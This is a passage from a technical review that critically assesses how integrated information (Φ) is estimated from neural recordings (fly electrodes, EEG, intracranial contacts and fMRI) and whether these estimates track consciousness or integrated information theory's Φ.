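Barrett and Seth compared whole-minus-sum Φ with their extension of the 2008 measure on nine networks, and the two measures agreed to within about 5% on seven. The other two networks had been evolved, one with varying connection strengths and one with equal strengths. With varying strengths, whole-minus-sum Φ was 0.2965 nats and the extended measure was 0.2647. With equal strengths, the values were 0.2502 and 0.1254.

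In this last network, as described earlier, the normalised values of the best two partitions differ by less than 1%. Replacing the empirical distribution with the maximum entropy distribution changed Φ by 1 to 5% in several other networks, so a similar change here could easily reverse the order of the two partitions. The order did reverse, with whole-minus-sum Φ selecting an even division and the extended measure an uneven one. Both measures report the unnormalised value, which is much lower for the uneven division, so the extended measure gave half the result. The disagreement therefore comes mainly from the rule for choosing a partition, and it does not show that the two measures assign very different amounts of information to the same partition.

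The close agreement elsewhere supports using whole-minus-sum Φ in place of the 2008 measure in small linear networks, but not in place of the IIT 3.0 measure, because the 2008 measure itself agrees only loosely with IIT 3.0.

### Turning a recording into a transition matrix

To run the algorithm on a recording, an analyst marks each channel as on when its voltage is above a threshold, usually the channel's median or mean, and off otherwise. The analyst then counts transitions at a chosen lag. For example, if a state of four channels occurred 150 times and channel 1 was on after the lag in 60 of those cases, the entry for that state and channel 1 is 0.4. The software uses these frequencies as if an experimenter had put the brain into each state and watched what followed.

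The data required grow quickly with the number of channels. Four channels have 16 states, so a recording of 2,250 samples gives an average of about 140 transitions per state. Ten channels have 1,024 states, so the same recording gives only about two. With two observations, an estimated probability can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and a unit that is really on half the time looks perfectly predictable in half of cases. *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings* points out that this false certainty may raise Φ.

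If a state never occurs, its row of the matrix is empty and the analyst has to choose how to fill it. Studies usually average Φ over states, weighted by how often each one occurs, so the missing state's own Φ doesn't count. Its row still affects the result because step 3 treats all previous states as equally likely, including those that never occurred.

Thresholding also discards most of the information in a voltage. A Gaussian channel with a correlation of 0.9 with its earlier value carries 0.830 nats about that value, but only 0.282 nats remain after the signal is split at the median. The loss depends on the threshold. Under the theory, the right description is the one that gives the highest Φ, but finding it would require searching through every possible definition of the states.

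Thresholding also creates memory. Suppose the same channel is Markovian before thresholding. When it is on now, the probability that it will be on at the next step is 88% if it was also on one step ago, but 69% if it was off. The transition matrix cannot represent this difference because its next state depends only on the present one.

Hidden common inputs can make unconnected channels look connected. For example, a hidden source might be on or off and keep its state from one step to the next with a probability of 90%. Two channels, A and B, each show the source's state correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. When A is on, it has a 71% chance of being on at the next step if B is also on, and a 50% chance if B is off. B appears to influence A, although forcing B on would have no effect on A. Leung and colleagues describe an equivalent case in which two flies watch the same stimulus,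 so that activity in one brain predicts activity in the other.

### Flies under anaesthesia

Leung and colleagues applied IIT 3.0 to recordings from 13 fruit flies, first awake and then under isoflurane, a gas anaesthetic. They inserted a probe with 16 electrodes through the eye towards the centre of the brain and subtracted neighbouring electrodes to get 15 channels. From each condition they used 18 seconds without visual stimulation, sampled 1,000 times a second and divided into eight segments of 2.25 seconds. They binarised each channel at its median within the segment, used a lag of 4 milliseconds, and calculated Φ for all 1,365 sets of four channels.

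Average Φ was 0.012 lower under anaesthesia (one-tailed p = 0.013), and it fell significantly in 12 of the 13 flies. Both conditions had the same amount of data, so recording length is unlikely to have caused the difference. But the awake recording always came first, so the design does not separate the drug's effect from the passage of time.

Single-channel mechanisms had by far the largest φ and the largest proportional drop under anaesthesia. Leung and colleagues had expected mechanisms of several channels to be affected most, because anaesthesia is thought to disrupt long-distance communication. They suggest that φ for a single channel may partly reflect how well the channel predicts itself. Self-prediction does not explain the fall in Φ, because single-channel mechanisms contributed nothing to it.

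They also trained a classifier to tell waking segments from anaesthetised ones. Within individual flies, using all 15 φ values was 8.6 percentage points more accurate than using Φ. For flies outside the training data, the advantage was less than one point and not significant. A single channel's φ did about as well as Φ within flies, so these results give little reason to prefer the computationally demanding system-level Φ as a marker of anaesthesia.

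Φ was above zero throughout the probe, which Leung and colleagues take as evidence of feedback across a brain that many regard as largely feedforward. This conclusion is weaker than the finding about anaesthesia, because a feedforward system has a Φ of exactly zero only when the transition matrix is exact and includes every relevant unit. Sampling error or a hidden input can make Φ positive. Neighbouring channels in this study also share an electrode, which could have the same effect.

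### The timescale at which Φ peaks

IIT holds that consciousness exists at the timescale where Φ is highest. *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings* tested whether one can find such a peak after thresholding. It began with two simulated channels that influenced each other after a delay of ten steps. Φ was highest at ten steps, whether the analysis varied the timescale by comparing states further apart or by averaging the voltages over longer bins.

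The peak stayed at about ten steps when the delays varied randomly between 9 and 11 and when a third channel went unobserved. However, when the states compared were further apart, peak Φ fell from about 0.13 with fixed delays to 0.025 with variable ones. The method can therefore find a timescale when its assumptions are mildly violated, even though it gives a very different value of Φ.

Pairs of channels from the same 13 flies showed no such peak. Φ fell steadily as the lag grew and rose steadily as the bins grew, both in waking and under anaesthesia. The ratio of waking to anaesthetised Φ did peak, but only when the analysis varied the lag. A fitted curve peaked at about 5 milliseconds, although by eye the highest ratios were between 8 and 16 milliseconds. The theory's prediction concerns the peak of Φ itself, so a peak in the ratio is at best weak support.

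#### Spikes instead of voltages

Neurons' spikes give a more natural definition of on and off. *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* sorted each animal's recorded neurons into four groups and counted a group as on if any of its neurons fired within a time window. It then ran the IIT 4.0 algorithm on the 16 resulting states. The recordings averaged 75 minutes of waking per mouse, or about 90,000 windows of 50 milliseconds.

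The arbitrary choice is now the length of the window rather than the voltage threshold. In the visual cortex of 19 mice, Φ was highest with windows of about 50 milliseconds. In the frontal cortex of 11 rats, Φ was *higher* in non-REM sleep than in waking when windows were under 100 milliseconds, but lower when they were between 200 and 300. A longer window also makes it more likely that at least one neuron in a group fires, so changing the window changes the states as well as the timescale.

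Shuffling the order of the states in the mouse data brought Φ close to zero, so the values depend on the transitions. Firing rate was a more serious concern, since neurons fired less in non-REM sleep. Randomly deleting spikes to equalise the rates removed the difference in Φ between waking and non-REM sleep in the mice. Φ was then significantly lower in REM sleep than in waking, which the theory would not suggest, since people often dream in REM sleep. In the rats, Φ was still lower in non-REM sleep, clearly so compared with REM sleep but only marginally compared with waking.

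### Resting-state fMRI under propofol

In *An implementation of integrated information theory in resting-state fMRI*, Nemirovsky, Popiel and colleagues (2023) scanned 17 healthy volunteers while they were awake, under mild and deep sedation with the anaesthetic propofol, and during recovery. They studied 11 networks of brain regions whose activity rises and falls together at rest, and reduced each to five regions. They counted a region as on when its signal was above its own mean.

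Each scan had only 245 time points, one every two seconds, or an average of fewer than eight for each of the 32 states. Nemirovsky and colleagues found that single scans gave unreliable results, so they joined the scans of different people end to end. The 17 scans together provide about 130 time points per state. The joins add only 16 false transitions, but the combined matrix describes a mixture of people and may not describe any one brain.

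Φ followed the level of awareness most clearly in the frontoparietal and dorsal attention networks, which support cognitive control and directed attention. In both, Φ was significantly lower in deep sedation than in waking and rose again in recovery, exceeding its waking value in the frontoparietal network. Most other networks showed no consistent pattern, and Φ was highest in a sensorimotor network that barely responded to the drug.

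The statistical tests probably overstate these differences. Nemirovsky and colleagues got 17 values for each condition by leaving out one person at a time and combining the recordings of the other 16, and they used the standard deviation of these values as the standard error. Any two of the combined recordings share 15 people, so the values are bound to be similar. For an ordinary average of 17 people, this method gives a standard error almost four times too small.

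The data also violated the algorithm's assumption that the regions' next states are independent of one another once the present state is known. A matrix with one column per region can represent the transitions only if this holds. Nemirovsky and colleagues converted their full table of state-to-state transitions to that form and back. The result differed from the original table, so the conversion had lost some of the dependence between regions.

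Nemirovsky and colleagues compared Φ with three simpler measures. Causal density followed awareness in the same two networks as Φ and in two others. The average correlation between regions followed it in 10 of the 11 networks. They count this against correlation, because they expect consciousness to depend on some networks more than others. That expectation may be right, but a measure chosen because it fits the expectation can't provide independent evidence for it.

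Φ* also followed awareness in two networks, the cingulo-opercular and the cingulo-parietal, though these were not the same two as for Φ. It changed little in most of the others, and it did not drop significantly when Nemirovsky and colleagues shuffled the time points. They conclude that Φ* is less sensitive to cause and effect. By definition, though, Φ* cannot exceed the information that the past carries about the present, and shuffling removes that information. The true Φ* of the shuffled data is therefore zero, so the lack of a drop suggests a problem with the estimate. One possible cause is sampling bias. With five on-off channels and about 4,000 shuffled time points, counting states gives an average of about 0.12 nats of lagged information when the true value is zero. The study's results for Φ* are therefore not good evidence against the measure.

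## Results from brain recordings

Most researchers who compute Φ from covariances want to test IIT's prediction that integrated information falls when a person or animal loses consciousness. They have used electrodes on and in the brain, scalp EEG and fMRI. Some measures fell and others rose, and one did both in different frequency bands of the same recordings.

### Φ* in waking, sleep and sedation

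Oizumi and colleagues tested Φ* on recordings from an awake macaque, so their results cannot show whether Φ* falls with loss of consciousness. The monkey had 128 electrodes on the surface of its left hemisphere. Subtracting neighbouring electrodes gave 64 bipolar channels, sampled 1,000 times a second. They assumed that the signals were Gaussian, used the atomic partition, and averaged the covariances from 2-second windows over 600 seconds. Averaging 300 windows makes the estimates more stable, but it treats ten minutes of brain activity as one stationary process. Φ* peaked at a lag of about 20 milliseconds. Stochastic interaction stayed high at long lags even as the lagged information approached zero, which is the measure's main fault.

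Munn, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Neuronal connected burst cascades bridge macroscale adaptive signatures across arousal states*, mainly aimed to build a computer model of neurons in the cortex and match it to recordings, but they also compared Φ* between states. They used the atomic partition, 20-second epochs and a lag of 15 milliseconds. They chose the lag that had given the highest Φ* in the simulated neurons, which avoided tuning it to the recordings.

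In two macaques with 64 bipolar channels each, Φ* rose significantly from sleep to waking. Munn and colleagues also analysed 256-electrode EEG from 20 volunteers sedated with dexmedetomidine. Researchers repeatedly woke the volunteers and asked what they had been experiencing. In the 20 seconds before waking, Φ* was lower when volunteers reported no experience than when they reported dreaming. It was highest when they were awake (p < 0.001).

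This is some of the best evidence for a link with consciousness, because the researchers asked people about their experience instead of assuming that unresponsive people had none. Φ* also did better than the two measures Munn and colleagues compared it with. Signal complexity did not distinguish dreaming from unconsciousness, and a measure of how widely each channel connects across the network was lower in dreaming than in either of the other states. But in the macaques, the slope of the power spectrum also differed between sleep, waking up and being awake, and it is much simpler to compute than Φ*.

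The human values may contain a large sampling error. Munn and colleagues filtered the EEG to below 55 Hz, so 20 seconds of data contain at most about 2,200 independent samples. If 200 channels remained after cleaning, chance correlations would add about 9 nats to the lagged information from which Φ* is calculated. Munn and colleagues describe no correction for this. The error depends on the frequency content of the EEG, which changes with sedation, so it may not cancel out in comparisons between states.

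The review *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2026) describes a further test of Φ* by Afrasiabi and colleagues in 2021. They recorded brain activity in macaques during waking, sleep, anaesthesia and electrical stimulation of the thalamus, a deep brain structure that exchanges signals with the cortex. According to the review, Φ* identified the animals' state better than entropy or mutual information did, and only Φ* tracked the fine changes caused by stimulation.

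### Two measures called Φ_AR

Two studies report results for a measure called Φ_AR but calculate it with different formulas. *Estimating the Integrated Information Measure Phi from High-Density Electroencephalography* (Kim, Hudetz and colleagues, 2018) uses the formula for stochastic interaction. *Consciousness transitions during epilepsy seizures through the lens of integrated information theory* (Baglivo, Campora and colleagues, 2024) uses the whole-minus-sum formula. Synchronised activity tends to raise one of these quantities and lower the other, as correlated noise did in the two-node model.

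#### EEG under anaesthesia

Kim and colleagues analysed EEG from 19 healthy volunteers, ten given ketamine and nine given propofol followed by isoflurane. They kept 96 of 128 channels, referenced them to their average, and took two minutes from each state in 6-second epochs. They filtered the signals into five frequency bands. Because they could not search every partition of 96 channels, they drew 600 random sets of eight channels, found the weakest bipartition of each set, and averaged the results. They also subtracted the median Φ of 20 shuffled recordings. The paper gives no value for the lag.

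Under both ketamine and propofol, average Φ fell in the alpha band (8–13 Hz) but rose in the delta (0.1–4 Hz), theta (4–8 Hz) and gamma (25–45 Hz) bands. Baglivo and colleagues cite a 2023 EEG study by Dong and colleagues that also found lower alpha-band Φ with deeper sedation. The alpha result may be repeatable, but IIT gives no reason to count that band and ignore the others. Alpha-band Φ also stayed below its initial level after people began responding again.

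Five of the nine volunteers given isoflurane reached burst suppression, a state of deep anaesthesia in which short bursts of strong activity alternate with near silence. Stochastic interaction was close to zero in the silent periods, but during the bursts it was similar to or higher than in waking. The formula should give high values for bursts because they are highly synchronised, so these values are weak evidence of conscious-like integration.

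Kim and colleagues concluded that average Φ alone was not enough to distinguish all the states. They could distinguish them when they also used the strength of connections between channels and the distribution of both quantities over the scalp. This shows that the combined measures describe the recordings well, but it does not separate Φ's contribution from that of connection strength.

The researchers also tried to check the Gaussian assumption by comparing their regression-based measure with its Gaussian version. Both use the same covariances, so their agreement does not show that the data are Gaussian. A comparison with Φ* was more informative. Φ* followed a broadly similar pattern across states, except that it was well above zero during the silent periods. By definition, Φ* cannot exceed stochastic interaction across the same partition, so the discrepancy must come from how the researchers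 estimated or corrected one of the measures.

#### Epileptic seizures

Baglivo and colleagues studied 26 seizures in six patients who had electrodes implanted in the brain to prepare for possible surgery. For each patient they chose six contacts in the region where seizures began and six outside it. They reduced the sampling rate to 200 Hz, filtered the signals to 4–20 Hz, and calculated Φ_AR in 1-second windows at a lag of 250 milliseconds, using the normalised weakest bipartition. Two specialists rated the loss of consciousness in each seizure from 0 to 9.

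The size of the change in Φ_AR at seizure onset correlated with this rating at 0.78 outside the seizure region and 0.46 inside it. The change in signal power outside the region correlated with the rating at only 0.37 (p = 0.08). Power alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the result, though the study did not test whether Φ_AR still predicted the rating after adjustment for power.

The result is less secure than a correlation of 0.78 suggests, for several reasons:

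- The seizures came from only six people, and each person's seizures started and spread in the same way. Differences between patients could produce much of the correlation.
- The change was the *minimum* Φ_AR just after onset minus the *average* Φ_AR ten minutes earlier. Comparing a minimum with an average tends to show a drop even if nothing has changed.
- Each window provides 150 pairs of past and present states, but the narrow filter makes them worth only about 24 independent ones. Six unconnected contacts with activity spread evenly over the band would give an average Φ of about 0.4 nats across an even cut. The average change outside the seizure region was 0.57.

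During seizures, the contacts also became more strongly correlated and separated less clearly into groups, which Baglivo and colleagues interpret as too much integration and too little specialisation. Whole-minus-sum Φ falls when channels become more alike, so Φ_AR probably fell because synchrony increased, not because the contacts communicated less. Stochastic interaction might well have risen in the same recordings.

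### Pairs of brain regions in fMRI

Calculating Φ for two regions at a time avoids the search for a partition. Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024), in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, did this for all 102,831 pairs of 454 brain regions. They used resting fMRI from 15 volunteers before, during and after propofol anaesthesia, and from 22 patients with chronic disorders of consciousness after severe brain injury. They first estimated the neural activity behind each fMRI signal to reduce the effect of blood flow on the signal's timing.

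Luppi and colleagues looked for changes that occurred under anaesthesia, reversed on recovery, and also separated the patients from awake volunteers. Revised Φ_R, which adds back the redundancy that whole-minus-sum Φ subtracts twice, showed decreases and increases, with the decreases outweighing the increases overall. The decreases were mainly in the default mode network, and those in its front and rear midline regions remained when the researchers changed the brain atlas or the statistical threshold. The increases, some of which were in the frontal lobe, depended more on the method. For whole-minus-sum Φ, the only changes that met all three criteria were increases.

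Luppi and colleagues take this contrast as evidence for the validity of Φ_R. This argument is partly circular, although there are good mathematical reasons to prefer Φ_R. If researchers favour a measure because it falls when consciousness does, its fall in the same data cannot also count as a test of the theory. Luppi and colleagues acknowledge that an average over pairs is not the integrated information of the whole brain, and that Φ_R follows the 2008 version of IIT, not the later ones.

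*Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* applied the same pairwise method to 15 people, 5 macaques, 4 marmosets and 43 mice. Average Φ_R was lower under anaesthesia than during waking in eight of the nine combinations of species and anaesthetic. It did not fall significantly in the ninth, mice given medetomidine with isoflurane. In people, it rose again after the anaesthetic wore off.

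Whole-minus-sum Φ did not fall in any of the four species, which helps to explain these results. Φ_R adds redundancy, the information that both regions carry, back to whole-minus-sum Φ. In the marmosets, Φ_R fell while whole-minus-sum Φ rose, so the fall in Φ_R came from a loss of redundancy that was larger than the change in either measure.

#### Waking an animal without removing the drug

The same paper analysed another experiment, which separates the effect of a drug from the effect of losing consciousness. Researchers stimulated the central thalamus of two macaques while still giving them propofol, and the animals became responsive. Φ_R rose with the stimulation, and the higher voltage had the strongest effect on both Φ_R and behaviour. The presence of propofol therefore cannot by itself explain the low Φ_R under anaesthesia.

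Stimulation of a nearby control site did not wake the animals. It had no clear effect on Φ_R at high voltage but produced a small, significant increase at low voltage. Φ_R can therefore rise without responsiveness returning, although the control data came from one animal.

The paper also tested how well Φ_R, whole-minus-sum Φ, causal density and the net flow of information together predicted a behavioural arousal score from 0 to 11. The four measures explained 57% of the score's variance, and Φ_R accounted for about half of that. This usefully compares measures of information dynamics, but it does not show whether Φ_R predicts arousal better than ordinary correlation or signal strength would.

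### Where the studies agree and disagree

In this table, "Φ" without a subscript means whole-minus-sum Φ.

| Study | Subjects and recording | Measure | Result | Checks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oizumi and colleagues | Macaque, 64 cortical channels | Φ* | Awake only | Range of lags |
| Munn and colleagues | 2 macaques, 64 cortical channels | Φ* | Lower in sleep | Other complexity and network measures |
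| Munn and colleagues | 20 people, EEG | Φ* | Lower when unconscious, intermediate in dreaming | Other complexity and network measures |
| Kim and colleagues | 19 people, sets of 8 EEG channels | Stochastic interaction | Lower in alpha; higher in delta, theta and gamma | Shuffled data, number of channel sets |
| Baglivo and colleagues | 6 patients, 6 contacts per set | Φ | Larger change with greater loss of consciousness | Signal power |
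| Luppi and colleagues | 15 volunteers and 22 patients, fMRI pairs | Φ_R | Lower overall, with some increases | Brain atlas, statistical thresholds |
| Luppi and colleagues | Same | Φ | Only increases in common | – |
| *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers* | Four species, fMRI pairs | Φ_R | Lower in 8 of 9 comparisons | Recovery, thalamic stimulation |
| *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers* | Same | Φ | Unchanged in humans and macaques, higher in marmosets and mice | – |

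Φ_R has given the most consistent results, across several drugs and four species, but all the evidence comes from pairs of fMRI signals. The evidence for Φ* comes from faster recordings, including some made during dreaming, though Kim and colleagues did not find a simple fall in every state. Whole-minus-sum Φ has given the least consistent results. It changed with consciousness in seizures, but in fMRI it did not change in the expected direction.

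The type of recording may matter as much as the formula. Luppi and colleagues cite an earlier study that used electrodes on the monkey cortex and found that the balance shifted from synergy towards redundancy during anaesthesia. In fMRI, whole-minus-sum Φ, which roughly measures the same balance, stayed the same or moved the other way. Both results could be correct, because cortical electrodes track changes over milliseconds while fMRI tracks blood oxygen over seconds.

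Such measures can also fall while people are conscious, as raw synergy did in the MEG recordings that Liardi and colleagues analysed from volunteers under LSD, ketamine and psilocybin. The studies also define loss of consciousness differently. Kim and colleagues used failure to respond to a command, but people can dream while unresponsive, as the dexmedetomidine study showed. A measure that follows responsiveness could therefore appear to track consciousness under one definition but not under another.

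### What else changes with consciousness

Comparing brain states can show that a measure distinguishes waking from anaesthesia in a particular set of recordings. This may be enough for a clinical monitor if the measure also works on new patients. But many other properties of a recording change at the same time, so the comparison cannot show that the measure is Φ or that a change in integration caused the difference.

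**Signal power.** Multiplying a channel by a constant does not change whole-minus-sum Φ or Φ_R, but every recording contains noise from the electrodes and amplifier, and both measures can change when the brain's signals grow relative to that noise. In the two-node model with weights of 0.4 and recording noise with a variance of 1, doubling the amplitude of the brain's signals while keeping the noise and connections the same raises whole-minus-sum Φ from 0.052 to 0.072 nats and Φ_R from 0.132 to 0.230 nats. The silent periods of burst suppression contain little brain signal, so a value near zero is weak evidence of low integration.

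**Frequency content.** A rhythm's effect on Φ depends on how many of its cycles fit into the lag. At the 250-millisecond lag used for the seizures, a pure 5 Hz rhythm completes one and a quarter cycles and has no correlation with its earlier value. A 6 Hz rhythm completes one and a half cycles and has a perfect negative correlation with its earlier value. A shift of 1 Hz can therefore greatly change how well each channel predicts itself, which whole-minus-sum Φ subtracts. Anaesthetics and seizures both change the brain's rhythms.

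Volume conduction, the spread of electric currents through the brain, skull and scalp, makes each electrode record a mixture of sources. For example, two electrodes might record two unconnected sources of equal strength, each picking up the nearer source at full strength and the other at half strength. One source has a correlation of 0.9 with its previous value, and the other is uncorrelated with its past. Whole-minus-sum Φ between the electrodes is then 0.449 nats, although the sources do not interact. If the first source's correlation with its previous value drops to 0.5, Φ falls to 0.052 nats, which an analyst could easily mistake for a collapse of integration.

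Stochastic interaction would be 0.511 nats higher in both cases, because the mixing also creates correlations between electrodes at the same moment. This is a serious concern for the EEG results of Kim and colleagues. They argue that choosing channels at random and subtracting values from shuffled data reduces the problem. Random selection avoids using only close neighbours. But shuffling the channels separately destroys the correlations that volume conduction creates, so subtracting the shuffled values cannot remove its effect. A low value in the silent periods also does not show that the effect is small when the sources are active.

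**Referencing.** An EEG voltage is a difference between two places. Subtracting the average of all electrodes puts a share of every strong signal into every channel. Subtracting neighbouring electrodes from each other limits the effect of distant sources, but it also removes whatever the neighbours have in common, which in the two-node model is all the information carried over time. Munn and colleagues used neighbouring electrode pairs for the macaque recordings. For the human EEG, they used an average reference and then a spatial filter that emphasises local activity. Their Φ* values can be compared between states within each dataset, but not between the two species.

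Scalp and face muscles produce electrical activity that overlaps with the faster EEG rhythms, and they usually relax under anaesthesia. Kim and colleagues removed channels from the face and lower head, and Munn and colleagues removed components dominated by muscle and eye movements, but some contamination can remain. If muscle activity acts as independent noise in each channel, reducing it makes the brain signals look more strongly related. This might partly explain why Kim and colleagues found higher gamma-band values under propofol even though relative gamma power fell.

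fMRI is not affected by these currents, but anaesthetics also change breathing, heart rate and the tension of blood vessels. All of these can alter the blood-oxygen signal. Testing several drugs with different side effects, as *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers* did, makes a single side effect a less likely explanation without excluding the ones that the drugs share.

Recording fewer channels can raise or lower Φ, depending on which channels are chosen. For example, adding an unconnected third node to the two-node system makes the Φ of the whole zero, because cutting off that node loses nothing, but the original pair still has a Φ of 0.086. Baglivo and colleagues describe their values as a lower bound on the true Φ because the electrodes covered only part of the brain, but partial coverage does not guarantee a lower bound.

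**Unrecorded regions.** As with binarised recordings, a hidden common input can make unconnected channels look connected. Suppose a hidden source sends the same random signal to channel 1 after one step and to channel 2 after two. If this signal and each channel's own noise all have a variance of 1, channel 1 predicts the next value of channel 2, and whole-minus-sum Φ is 0.144 nats. Reducing the hidden signal's variance to 0.25 lowers Φ to 0.020 nats, although the channels are unconnected in both cases.

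The thalamus is an obvious candidate for such a source, since it sends signals to much of the cortex and anaesthetics affect it. The stimulation experiment shows that activating the central thalamus raises Φ_R, but stimulation might have done this by restoring communication between cortical regions or by sending related signals to many of them at once. Φ_R alone cannot distinguish these explanations when only the cortex is recorded.

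## Whether these measures track the integration the theory describes

With unlimited recordings, free of every confound in the previous section, a laboratory could calculate whole-minus-sum Φ or Φ_R exactly for the recorded channels. The result might still have little to do with the Φ of integrated information theory. Barrett and colleagues, several of whom helped to devise the time-series measures, argue that it cannot even approximate the theory's Φ, because that Φ has no definite value for a brain.

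### The argument that brains have no Φ

Calculating exact Φ requires a single probability for each next state given the present one, but in a system with memory that probability also depends on earlier states. The thresholded channel described earlier had an 88% or 69% chance of staying on, depending on its state one step before. The average is 86% in undisturbed activity, but would be 79% if an experimenter set the earlier state to on or off with equal probability. The value of exact Φ would depend on which average one used.

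The theory also requires a search over *grains* for the one with the highest integrated information. A grain is a choice of units, time steps and unit states, such as single neurons that either fire or stay silent within a millisecond. Barrett and Mediano (2019) point out in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that this search requires a value for every grain. A single grain with memory therefore leaves the Φ of the whole system undefined.

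Continuous variables cause a similar problem because they have no maximum entropy distribution. One could consider only grains with a finite number of levels, but nobody has shown that Φ stays below some limit as the levels become finer. If Φ kept rising, it would have no maximum.

Barrett and Mediano also objected that IIT 3.0 compared probability distributions using the distance between states, which can be defined in several ways. For on-off units, one can count the units that differ, but units with more levels allow several equally reasonable distances. For example, the states (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 7 apart if one adds the differences, 5 apart in a straight line, and 4 apart if only the largest difference counts. This objection largely no longer applies, because IIT 4.0 uses a different measure of information, which Albantakis and colleagues describe as the only one consistent with the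 theory's postulates. The 2026 paper relies on memory and continuity instead.

### Whether a fuller description removes the memory

A system often has memory only because the description leaves something out. Suppose someone records only A from the earlier example of two on-off units, A and B, that copy each other's previous state. A's present state gives no information about its next one, but its previous state determines the next one completely, because B held that state in the meantime.

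Adding either B or A's previous state to the description removes the memory. In the second case, the entries "A now" and "A one step ago" swap values at each step, as A and B do. By the 2008 definition, either description gives 2 bits of integrated information. But a single unit with an internal delay could produce the same record, and it would also get 2 bits. Something inside that unit must store the old state, but the record does not show whether the store is a separate part or what else affects it. An experimenter can switch B on or off but cannot change A's previous state.

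A longer history can therefore make a system Markovian without showing what its parts are. In some systems, even an endless history does not help. Barrett and Mediano argue that if we make the past random and independent and extend it further and further back, the resulting probabilities need not converge, for example when the underlying process is a random walk.

Proponents of IIT fill the gap differently. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) start from the finest units that anyone can observe and manipulate, which they assume to be on-off and memoryless. They derive every coarser grain from these units. To put a coarse unit into a given state, they put its fine units into each sequence of states that corresponds to that state, equally often.

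Suppose one treats A and B as a single coarse unit that counts as on whenever A is on. Switching it on means switching A on, with B on in half the cases. The coarse unit has exactly a 50% chance of being on at the next step whether it is switched on or off, so its present state has no effect on its next one. Its φ_s is therefore defined but zero, which is lower than the φ_s of the grain that treats A and B separately.

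This rule answers part of Barrett and Mediano's argument, although Marshall and colleagues do not present it as a reply. A coarse grain with memory no longer makes Φ undefined if a finite, memoryless level lies beneath it. Whether the brain has such a level is a question for physics. Barrett and colleagues note that the most successful fundamental theories describe continuous fields, although space and time might turn out to be discrete at the smallest scales. The conclusion that Φ is undefined for brains is therefore less certain than the claim that nobody can compute it.

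### The right grain

The choice of grain can greatly change integrated information. In one of Marshall and colleagues' examples, four fine units have a φ_s of at most 0.044. Grouping them into two coarse units, each on only when both of its members are on, raises φ_s to 1.004.

Searching all grains is infeasible even for very small systems. In an eight-unit example, each of two coarse units consists of four fine units observed over two time steps. There are 2^256 − 2 (about 10^77) ways to sort each coarse unit's possible sequences into "on" and "off". Marshall and colleagues tried one natural choice, which gave a φ_s of 1.118, but this is only a lower bound on the maximum. They say their principles can offer at most "heuristic guidance" for real brains.

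Marshall and colleagues suggest that if the brain's units are minicolumns, narrow columns of neurons running through the cortex, the time step is around 30 milliseconds. In that case, an EEG analysis with a lag of 4 milliseconds would use the wrong units and time step. Some researchers imitate part of the theory's search. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) calculated Φ_R between pairs of electrodes and kept the highest value across several time windows. This varies the time step but still treats the electrodes as the units.

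IIT gives a special role to the grain with the highest φ_s, and nobody knows how values at other grains relate to the value at that one. So when a time-series measure fails to fall under anaesthesia, proponents can fairly say it was computed at the wrong grain, but they then cannot treat a fall at the same grain as strong support for the theory.

### Mixing the channels

The analyst also has to choose what each channel represents. Earlier, replacing the two nodes with their sum and difference changed Φ to zero. The table below adds other mixtures of the same nodes, again with weights of 0.4 and independent noise. Each pair of channels is enough to recover the nodes exactly. All values are in nats.

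| What the two channels contain | Whole | Φ | Φ_R | Φ_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node each | 0.511 | 0.086 | 0.298 | 0.206 |
| Each node plus a tenth of the other | 0.511 | −0.026 | 0.242 | 0.206 |
| Each node plus half of the other | 0.511 | −0.385 | 0.063 | 0.206 |
| Each node minus half of the other | 0.511 | 0.475 | 0.493 | 0.206 |
| Sum and difference of the nodes | 0.511 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

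A leak of one tenth between the channels is enough to make whole-minus-sum Φ negative. Subtracting half of the neighbouring signal, as some EEG filters do to emphasise local activity, raises it to more than five times its unmixed value. Φ_G stays the same in the first four rows because the mixing only changes how strongly the noise is correlated. Φ_G and the other measures compared earlier all fall to zero for the sum and difference channels, because those two channels do not influence each other.

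Barrett and Seth asked whether the coordinates that maximise Φ might be a system's natural ones. In the two-node model they are not. Subtracting more of each node from the other, up to nearly all of it, makes Φ approach the full 0.511 nats that the system carries, because each resulting channel alone becomes almost useless for prediction. The same would happen for two unconnected channels, one with memory and one without, since the sum and difference of the two nodes are such a pair. Tegmark's *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014) raises a related question for physics as a whole, which is how to divide the world into parts given only its state and its equations.

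The current theory restricts the choice of units. Marshall and colleagues do not allow two coarse units to share a fine unit, which rules out using the sum and the difference of two nodes together, because each contains both nodes. The rule is sensible, but under it EEG channels are not valid units, because neighbouring scalp electrodes pick up many of the same sources.

Changing an EEG reference can mix the channels without losing information. If a laboratory switches the reference from one recorded electrode to another, it can undo the subtraction, so the lagged information of the whole system stays the same, but Φ generally changes. *A Mathematical Framework for EEG Functional Connectivity* points out that subtracting the average of all electrodes removes one dimension from the data and changes the covariances.

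Comparisons between conditions may be more robust than the values themselves. *The Effect of Electroencephalogram (EEG) Reference Choice on Information-Theoretic Measures* describes an earlier study in which two other measures of integration and complexity were lower when each electrode was compared with its neighbours than with the overall average. With either reference, both measures were higher with eyes closed than with eyes open. This is encouraging, but neither measure was a version of Φ, and two references are a small sample of the possible mixtures.

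### Watching and intervening

Proponents of IIT have a more basic objection to time-series measures. Albantakis and colleagues hold that to exist physically is to have causal power, which one establishes by manipulating a system and observing the result. Their transition probabilities describe what happens after someone *sets* the system to a state, which may differ from what happens after the system reaches that state by itself.

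A recording can fail to show a working connection. Suppose unit B switches on whenever A or C was on a moment earlier. If A switches on and off at random during the recording while C stays on, B is always on and its activity carries no information about A. With C off, B's next state would match A's current state. If an experimenter set A and C to all four combinations equally often, A's state would provide 0.216 nats of information about B's next state. A longer recording would not reveal the connection unless C switched off.

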